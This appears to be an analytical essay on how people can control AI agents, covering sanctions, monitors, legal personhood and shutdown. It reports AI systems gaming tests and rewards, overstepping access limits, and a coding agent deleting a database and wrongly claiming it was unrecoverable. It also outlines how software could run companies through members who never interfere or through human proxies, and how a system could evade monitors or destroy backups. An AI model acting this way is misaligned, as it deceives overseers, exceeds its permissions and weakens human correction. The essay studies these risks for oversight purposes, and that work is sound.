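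Models change their behaviour when they read about penalties, but mentioning a weak penalty can make a model comply less than mentioning none. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models buy office supplies for a simulated company. An environmental rule required certified suppliers, the cheapest of which charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800. When the instructions stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no fine, ten of the models obeyed it every time. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%. A likely fine of $7,200 brought it back to 100%.

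Becker's formula predicts that the small fine won't deter anyone, since it only equals the saving from breaking the rule. But it also predicts more violations with no fine at all, which is not what happened. Some models seem to treat a rule as binding until there is a fine for breaking it. People can react the same way. When Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late.

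The company, not the model, would pay these fines, so the experiment shows how models respond to their user's costs and gives little evidence that the models themselves have anything to lose. Most of the models were also small or cheap, and Okamoto and colleagues ran each condition only 25 times. Still, a company couldn't assume that mentioning a penalty would make its AI agent more honest.

Telling models that they will be inspected has mixed effects too. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave models programming tasks in which one test contradicted the specification, so code that followed the specification could not pass every test. In half of the attempts, they told the models that a human auditor would review every change. With this warning, GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate fell from 97% to 75% and Kimi K3's from 95% to 43%. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models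 hardly changed their behavior, Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time, and two Claude models never did. The preregistered analysis, which pooled the original five models, found no significant effect, so the results for individual models are only suggestive.

A clear instruction prevented cheating much better than the auditor did. With one added sentence instructing them to follow the specification and report the conflict, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. Much of the cheating may therefore have come from models inferring that their user wanted the tests to pass. That is easier to fix than cheating that serves a model's own aim, but threatening punishment is the wrong way to fix it.

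In some group games, people contribute more to a common pot once members can punish each other. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares an experiment of this kind with the same game played by AI agents. Punishment raised people's contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens, but the AI agents' contributions fell slightly at every model size.

Reputation can work better if the system needs future customers. In a simulated market, *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tested rules that lower an AI seller's reputation when buyers complain. Sellers instructed to exploit the rules did less harm when every excess complaint lowered their reputation than when the penalty came only after complaints crossed a threshold, because a threshold lets a seller cheat without penalty while complaints stay below it. A perfectly calculating seller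 could still hide a little lying among mistaken complaints.

AI systems, then, only partly meet the condition that sanctions matter to them, and how far they meet it varies by model. The companies that own the systems do care about fines. If the wholesaler has to pay for its agent's mistakes, the director has a reason to check the agent's work, but she can't count on the agent having a reason to check it too.

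### Independent witnesses

A second reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, as copies of one model tend to do. An AI reviewer may also have the same training as the AI agent it watches, or even be the same model.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that AI agents can also become less independent by seeing each other's work. The agents wrote programs that had to pass a set of tests, including a faulty one that rejected correct code. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. Working alone, agents running one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether it had passed. Among those who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest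 work.

If four independent agents each have a 7% chance of cheating, all four will cheat in about one case in 42,000. If all four have seen a cheat accepted and each now has a 94% chance of cheating, all four will cheat in 78% of cases. A director who treated agreement among the four as confirmation would then be badly misled.

Catching the cheat didn't fully solve the problem. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that the agents may have taken acceptance as permission, or that the record may have shown them a method that worked. Both probably contributed. When agents had no cheat to copy, adding one sentence saying that code that passed the tests would be accepted raised the number who cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68.

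Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating when no label showed whether a cheat had succeeded. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated after a warning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never joined in the cheating, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

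Vaid planted the initial cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. The habit also didn't always last. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but every agent followed the rule on the next. The results therefore don't show how often AI teams go wrong at work, but they do show that a model's honesty when tested alone is a poor guide to its honesty in a team.

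Companies can make AI witnesses more independent by using models from different developers and by not letting reviewers see each other's verdicts, as when two teachers mark the same exam separately. They can also check AI witnesses' reports against evidence that doesn't come from AI systems, such as a bank statement or a warehouse stock count. Companies have to arrange for this independence, because adding copies of the same agent doesn't provide it.

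### Rivals that do not collude

Bowkis suggests debate, in which two equally capable models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Each can win by exposing the other's lies, so the judge doesn't need to know as much as they do. The method depends on lies being easier to refute than to tell convincingly, and Bowkis accepts that people may be unable to judge a debate between sufficiently powerful models.

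Human rivals often collude, as in price-fixing cartels. Governments break up cartels partly by offering leniency to the first member that confesses, which works because each company fears the fine and distrusts the others. Rewarding an AI system for exposing another works only if it wants the reward. Copies of one model with the same aims would have little reason to betray each other, while models with different aims would have more.

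Rival models can also fail together without colluding. Okamoto and colleagues' twelve models came from eleven developers and reacted very differently to most kinds of pressure. But when an employee said the order was urgent, and the instructions described the rule neutrally and enforcement as weak, every model's compliance fell to 9% or less. An explicit instruction to obey the law whatever users asked restored only one model to 100%. Adding a second model from another developer would have been little help here, but a purchasing system that refused uncertified suppliers would have blocked the prohibited purchases by all twelve.

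### Time to react

Courts and regulators can take years to act, as they did with Volkswagen. That is often fast enough for harm that builds up slowly and that money can compensate, but it is too slow to stop a system that can finish a damaging plan in an afternoon.

Institutions can make a fast AI system wait. A bank may hold a large payment overnight, and a land registry won't transfer a house the moment somebody asks. In Luuk's simulation, approval delays gave people more time to respond, provided the system didn't get around them. Whether a system can avoid such delays depends on how it carries out its plan. If it needs a building permit, for example, it has to wait for the office to open, but it can move cryptocurrency at any hour.

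### Known identity

A sanction has to reach whoever deserves it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates how hard this can be with a story set in 2030. A man lets an AI agent improve his internet connection, and the agent starts seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his home has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the models involved no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one decided to use that network.

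Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity, which connects an AI's action to a responsible person, from thick identity, which identifies a lasting AI entity with consistent goals. Thin identity resembles the "know your customer" rules that require banks to identify their customers. They argue that thin identity is necessary but not enough, because owners may be abroad or bankrupt, and even careful owners can't foresee everything their agents do. Similarly, if a shop employee attacks a customer, courts punish the employee and not only the shop.

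One proposal is a new kind of company, owned by people but run by AI systems. It would need a digital certificate for every legal act, so that anyone could trace the act to the company and its owners. It would also have its own money to lose. This is one answer to the problem of penalties that mean nothing to an AI system. Almost any goal requires resources, so a fine would hinder the system whatever its goal. But the fine would deter the system only if it looked far enough ahead to care. The proposal would also let AI systems manage property, which could increase their power if the owners stopped paying attention.

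Banks, cloud providers and employers can already establish thin identity by requiring it, but thick identity hardly exists. Shutting down one copy of a model does not punish the thousand others and may not affect the goal they share.

### Property, contracts and accounts

Today an AI system can't own anything in its own name, because the law lets only legal persons hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Legal persons include human beings and organisations such as companies, but not software. When the wholesaler's agent orders cheese, the company is the buyer and pays from its own account. To get an account for its own purposes, the agent would need a person or a company to open one.

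Several American states want to keep AI from gaining legal personhood. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Idaho passed a law against AI personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and in June bills were pending in five other states. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that the Oklahoma sponsor, Cody Maynard, compared AI to a hammer, which has no rights either. The Regulatory Review considers such laws premature because they permanently settle a question that researchers are still studying.

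These laws are partly about whether AI could be conscious, but they also affect control. An AI system that can't own property has to act through someone who can refuse. But it also has nothing a court could take away, which rules out the fines that Arbel and colleagues want to use.

### A company with no people in it

The law professor Shawn Bayern thinks software can already get most of the benefits of legal personhood in the United States. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes how, using a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible and very common kind of American company whose owners are called members:

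1. A person founds an LLC and is its only member.
2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a certain program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program and its equipment to the company.
4. The founder leaves, and the company has no members.

The company could then own a house or sign a contract, with the program making all its decisions. The company would still have to obey the law, and it would need a way to hire a lawyer, since otherwise anyone who sued it would win by default.

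Bayern and Scherer disagree about what happens to an LLC when its only remaining member, the founder, leaves. Under a model law that more than twenty states have used, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, and New York allows 180 days. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, points out that the operating agreement can change these defaults. Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, objects that New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so it stops being an LLC when the last one leaves. Bayern answers that the same law expressly provides for periods without members, so the definition can't rule them out. Bayern's reading seems better, but judges may still reject a result that no legislature intended.

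Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepts Bayern's reading and finds the result alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he expects companies run by software to be most successful in crime, because they would be "harder to catch and impossible to punish". He doubts that any government could keep software from running companies, because American states compete to attract companies and don't know who runs the ones they register. Congress later required most companies to report their real owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted those formed in the United States.

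A law that only denies AI personhood would not stop Bayern's method, because the company, not the program, is the legal person. Ohio's bill would also ban AI systems from owning property and holding management roles in companies, according to LexisNexis' *AI Industry Looking to Spend Big on State Races Next Year* (2025). But American courts generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed, so the method might work if even one state permits it.

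### Human proxies

Bayern also shows that the argument over memberless companies may not matter much in practice, because software can have members who never interfere. A founder could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members and require 990 of them to approve any change. If 20 have promised to vote against everything, no change can pass. Two companies could also own each other, or someone could enter a false name. With one cooperative member, software could run an ordinary LLC without these tricks.

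Cryptocurrency also lets software hold money without a bank approving an account, since whoever has the key can spend it. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) concluded that software could already do business for itself this way. It would still need a legal person to lease an office or warehouse.

People who are legally barred from a job can still get it through a proxy. Between 2020 and 2023, an Arizona woman named Christina Chapman helped North Koreans get remote jobs at more than 300 American companies under stolen identities. She kept their work laptops in her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States, and she handled their pay. The scheme brought in more than $17 million. An AI system with enough money could try to recruit someone like her, and laws about AI personhood would not prevent it.

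But a proxy can betray the AI system that relies on them. The only member of an LLC can usually rewrite its operating agreement and keep the profits. The system would have the same problem delegating to a proxy as the director has with her accountant, except that it can't sue if it isn't a legal person. The police can also question a proxy, and the proxy risks prison. In 2025 a judge sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years.

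## Whether people can notice, stop and undo what AI systems do

The threat of prison restrains a proxy only if somebody finds out what she is doing. Most other ways of controlling an AI system also depend on somebody noticing its behaviour in time. People have practical control if they notice harmful behaviour early enough, and correct enough of it, to keep the damage tolerable. Some people want guaranteed control, which means knowing before a system starts that it will never do serious harm. Nobody has guaranteed control over a surgeon or a bank, so we can learn little from its absence about whether people can manage AI systems in practice.

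### A proof about arbitrary programs

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is harmless. (A journal published the final version in 2021.) They rely on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single method can answer this correctly for every program and every input. The proof has five steps:

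1. Suppose there is a checker that examines any program and any input, and always decides correctly whether running them would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a second program that runs T on I in isolation and, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The second program is harmful if T stops, and harmless if T runs for ever.
4. The checker's verdict on the second program therefore also settles whether T stops.
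5. The checker could do this for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible. So there is no such checker.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent writes a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and empties the company's bank account if it finds one. Until November 2026, nobody knew whether this program was harmless. The program is harmless because the hypothesis is true, so the search will never succeed.

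So people can sometimes settle a particular case even though no method settles every case, and they only need to control the systems they build. Even Roman Yampolskiy, who argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that powerful AI can't be contained, concedes there that the proof holds only for arbitrary programs.

Particular cases can still be very hard. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. When they wrote, nobody had worked out the behaviour of about 40 programs with only five internal states. Volunteers settled all the five-state programs in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, more than 60 years after the problem was posed. A modern AI model is vastly larger, so a similar proof that one is harmless is unlikely.

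But a cautious overseer doesn't need a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking every harmful program and allowing every harmless one. An overseer who is willing to block some harmless programs can reject whatever she can't verify. The wholesaler's director, for example, could have kept the program away from the bank account instead of waiting for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The theorem would then not have applied, because it assumes that the system can carry out at least one harmful action.

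Alfonseca and colleagues answer that a superintelligence restricted in this way would be of little use. To help with epidemics or poverty, it would need powerful sensors and data about the world, and methods for proving that software is correct apply only to much narrower programs, such as those that schedule trains. They have a point about usefulness, and companies keep widening their agents' access for the same reason. But part of their argument applies equally to people. They quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber can in effect carry out any program. By that standard, the director can't contain her accountant either, but she manages the risk by not letting him sign payments alone.

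They also accept that people use phones every day without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war, and that this works in practice. They doubt the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but say computability theory can't settle the question.

### The comparison with aircraft

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped found Google's AI research group Google Brain, agrees that nobody can control AI perfectly, since its output is partly random. In an August 2026 podcast interview, reported by InternetUA's *Чи вийде ШІ з-під людського контролю* (2026), he compared AI with aircraft, which nobody can fully control because of the wind. Early flights killed people, but engineers learned from the crashes and made flying safe. Ng accepts that AI failures have already done harm, but he doesn't think they make a general loss of control inevitable.

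Experience can be good evidence of safety. If a system has done something n times without an accident, and every attempt carries the same independent risk, we can be 95% confident that the risk is below about

3 / n.

After 3,000 payments without a theft, for example, the risk per payment would be below 0.1%.

This reasoning works for wind because the strength of a gust doesn't depend on how valuable the flight is. It can fail for AI agents because they pursue aims. An agent could make 3,000 honest payments and then a dishonest one when the amount was large enough. Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested, which makes good test results weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

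Hijackers are more like AI systems than wind is, since they have aims and adapt to safeguards. Airlines fitted stronger cockpit doors after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out behind one and crashed the plane. Flying is still very safe, so Ng could reply that people can manage adversaries too. But hijackers are human and few in number, and airlines had decades to learn about them. A hijacking also leaves everybody else free to investigate it. Developers replace their models every few months, and what they learn about one may not hold for the next.

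### Noticing

Besides noticing, stopping and undoing what a system does, people with practical control must be able to do without it. (Redirecting a system usually means stopping it and starting again with new instructions or training.)

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form as if it might know something about a case. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to find out. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model filled in the form, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

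The tip did little damage because the site marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. This safeguard worked even though nobody recognised that an AI model had written the tip.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases from the same review. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies, and Anthropic informed every agency involved. It considers the real-world impact minimal and attributes most of the cases to the model working around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Both judgements come from the company that built the model.

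A company that keeps records of its models' actions may still take a long time to find an incident, because there are so many records to search. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet, Fortune (2026) reports. At five minutes per run, one person would need nearly 12,000 hours to read them all, or about six years of full-time work. Anthropic later extended the search to 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

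Software can read that much, but when incidents are rare, even an accurate monitor mostly raises false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches all three incidents in the 141,006 runs and wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand. It raises about 141 false alarms, and only 2% of its alarms are real. People who check such alarms soon come to expect them to be false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar problem in the company's training. Automated monitors flagged faulty training environments (the simulated tasks a model practises on), but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the faulty environments stayed in use longer.

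Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test records, after the tests had finished. During its cybersecurity tests, it now also runs a monitor that blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. People should therefore find out sooner about the kinds of behaviour the monitor can detect.

The wholesaler has less expertise than Anthropic and would probably notice less by reading its agent's records. But its suppliers call when they aren't paid, and such a call or a bank statement may reveal a problem sooner than a better monitor would. The exception is when the harm falls on someone who has no reason to complain to the company. The Philadelphia police, for instance, had no way of knowing that they should call Anthropic.

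### Stopping

Anthropic has had less trouble stopping its models than noticing what they do. After the July incidents, it paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. It also suspended the riskier training environments for several weeks, and most of this training had resumed by the end of August. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access in its internal evaluations in October.

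These were easy cases because Anthropic ran the evaluations itself and no customers depended on them. Cutting off the web also reduced the models' access without switching the models off. But when the company tests its agents without live websites, it learns less about how they will behave when customers use them on real ones.

Stopping everything would be much harder. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some releases and paused some training, but neither was stopping. Each would lose ground to its rivals if it stopped alone. Anthropic says it wants a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to slow down together.

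If a system does damage at a steady rate h until somebody switches it off, the total is

h × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act).

Knight Capital's program lost about $10 million a minute, and its staff spent most of the 45 minutes working out what was wrong and trying repairs. A clear rule about when to disconnect the system could have saved hundreds of millions of dollars. In the Philadelphia case, nearly all of the delay came from not noticing the problem, so a faster switch would have made no difference.

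Some developers give up the ability to switch off a model by publishing its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy, and the developer can't recall it. People can still switch off individual copies, but they have to find them first.

### Undoing

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then said the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried Replit's restore function anyway, and it brought the records back. Replit's head, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

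Lemkin got his data back because the agent hadn't deleted every copy, and because he tried to recover it even though the agent had told him that wouldn't work. People who want to undo an agent's actions therefore need backups it can't access, and a way to check them without asking the agent.

They also need to notice in time. Suppose the wholesaler keeps daily backups for 30 days. If its agent deletes the customer list, somebody will notice by lunchtime, and the company loses at most a day's changes. But if the agent starts entering wrong delivery addresses and nobody notices for 81 days, every remaining backup contains the mistakes.

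Developers can undo a model's training more completely than anyone can undo what a person has learned. In February 2026 Anthropic saw signs that its model Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards in training without doing the tasks properly. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it added excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a copy saved three days earlier, changed the training environments and continued from there. This worked because somebody noticed within days, whereas with an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had discovered similar behaviour only late in training.

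Restoring the model doesn't undo its effects outside the developer's computers, though. The Philadelphia police could delete a false tip from their records, but if detectives had used it to question a suspect at his workplace, his colleagues would still remember the visit.

### Doing without

People who can switch a system off may still decide not to, if they have come to rely on it. Suppose that p is the chance that something is seriously wrong, L is the loss if the system keeps running in that case, and C is the cost of switching it off. Switching it off is worthwhile if

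p > C / L.

If a fault in the wholesaler's agent would cost $500,000, and a week without the agent costs $5,000 because the clerks can still do the work by hand, the director should switch it off whenever she thinks the chance of a fault is above 1%. After the clerks have left, a week without it might cost $100,000, so she should wait until the chance is above 20%. Reasonable people will therefore use the switch later and less often, even though it works as well as before.

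AI companies themselves increasingly rely on AI. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026 and is speeding up work on the next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Anthropic probably depends on Claude less than that figure suggests, because its engineers could write code by hand again or use an older model. But they would work much more slowly and would have to maintain a large amount of code that no person wrote.

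Skills can also fade. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the decline. If reliance on AI explains the rest, C rises even when a company keeps all its staff.

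Outages give some idea of how well people manage without AI. ChatGPT was partly unavailable for more than ten hours on 10 June 2025, and on 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the web's traffic, cut many users off from both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. These outages were mostly a nuisance, but users expected the services to return the same day, and far fewer companies then relied on agents for work. The Cloudflare fault also shows that having a second AI supplier doesn't always help, because both may depend on the same company.

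A company can find out how much it would lose without an AI system by working without it for a while. Hospitals practise working without their computers, and the wholesaler could have its staff pay suppliers by hand one day a month. This keeps their skills fresh and keeps C low, though a competitor that skips the exercise saves a day's work. AI systems also need people to maintain them, but people can use this to stop the systems only if they can manage without the work the systems do.

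### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that reliance on AI could cost people their influence even if no AI system ever tries to take it from them. Their argument is roughly:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI will become able to replace people in most of these roles, usually more cheaply.
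3. Competition will push companies and governments to replace people, even where they would rather not.
4. Institutions that need people less will have less reason to serve them, and people will have fewer ways to put pressure on them.
5. Losses in one area will cause losses in others, for example when companies that no longer need workers pay for campaigns to change the law.
6. So people could permanently lose their influence over the future.

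The clerks at the wholesaler can threaten to strike as long as the company needs them to pay its suppliers. They lose this leverage once an AI agent does their work, even if the agent is perfectly aligned with the director's wishes. The director has no more choice than the clerks do if her competitors have already automated. The argument therefore doesn't assume that AI systems act against people, and aligning each system better with its owner wouldn't answer it.

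There is already some evidence that competition and convenience lead people to give up oversight. For example, some Claude Code users let the agent run without approval. The premise that AI will be able to replace people in most roles is a forecast, though less doubtful than it was in 2025. Most of the disagreement should be about whether institutions that don't need people would stop serving them.

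Pensioners are a counterexample. They do little paid work, yet governments take great care not to offend them, because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that votes count only because officials, soldiers and police would refuse to serve a government that ignored an election, and that AI could replace those people too. This is possible, but AI would have to take over far more than office work, and voters would have years to object.

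States that get much of their revenue from oil are another comparison, because they depend less on taxing their citizens. Many of them are autocracies, although political scientists dispute how much oil contributes to this. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive oil wealth if they are in place before it arrives. But Norway still needs its citizens to run its schools, courts and army, so its example doesn't show what would happen in a country that needed its citizens for almost nothing.

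The claim that disempowerment would be permanent is the easiest part of the argument to doubt. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that delegating decisions isn't enough to make it permanent, because people may keep the right to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. All realistic ways of reversing the loss would have to disappear. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect these to weaken, but fall far short of showing that they would all disappear. Their argument does explain why people might not react in time. Each replacement looks like an ordinary business decision, so there may never be an incident like the one in Philadelphia to alert them.

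### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever deliberately give up decisions to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

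The article also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that people would really want to turn life-critical and safety-critical cases over to AI. But he had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions than AI. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

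Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. Dean Ball, who doubts that an AI takeover could succeed and now works at OpenAI, told Axios that it is extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

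Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes AI governing people, but said that giving AI more independence in tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug could save many lives. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

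Amodei's distinction is useful, but some tasks fall on both sides of it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, calculating welfare debts looked like an administrative task, but to the people who received the demands, it was the government acting on them. It may be more helpful to ask whether people can reverse a decision. A city that allows self-driving cars can count crashes and withdraw its permission the next month. People who delegate this way still have control as long as they can bear the consequences of withdrawing. Nobody could run a similar trial of giving an AI system authority over a whole economy, and the system might be hard to remove if things went badly.

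Amodei's complaint about rivals is partly fair. "Human control" means little until a company says which decisions its agents may not make, and Wang and Altman didn't do that in their remarks. All three companies also have a commercial interest in how the public sees them, and Anthropic's shares had started trading only the week before. But Amodei's position doesn't specify who decides when a task has become part of governing, and most of the hard cases will be about this.

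### Systems that could hide or resist

People know about these incidents because somebody found them. To estimate how many nobody has found, a company could have two monitors search the same records separately. If one finds 20 incidents, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

The two monitors have found 25 different incidents between them, so we estimate that about five remain undetected. This estimate assumes that all incidents are equally easy to find and that the monitors miss them independently. A more capable system could hide its actions from both monitors, which would make the estimate too low. Both safe systems and systems that are good at hiding their actions would produce a record with few serious incidents.

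The evidence on stopping AI systems has a similar gap. Switching off web access for a test doesn't show that people could stop a system that had anticipated the attempt and copied itself elsewhere. Lemkin's agent was wrong about the backup, but it hadn't tried to destroy the backup. A system trying to make its changes permanent could first look for backups to destroy.

The record is also a poor basis for predicting that control will fail. In the July incidents, Anthropic's models were running without their usual safeguards in test environments that a contractor had mistakenly connected to the internet, and the models had been told they had no internet access. Such mistakes are fairly easy to fix. Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, this model attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. The company's released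 models didn't misbehave to the same degree in the same cybersecurity simulations. Some dangerous behaviour therefore seems to come from flaws in training that developers can find and remove. Nobody yet knows whether developers can keep finding these flaws when models understand the training better than the developers do.
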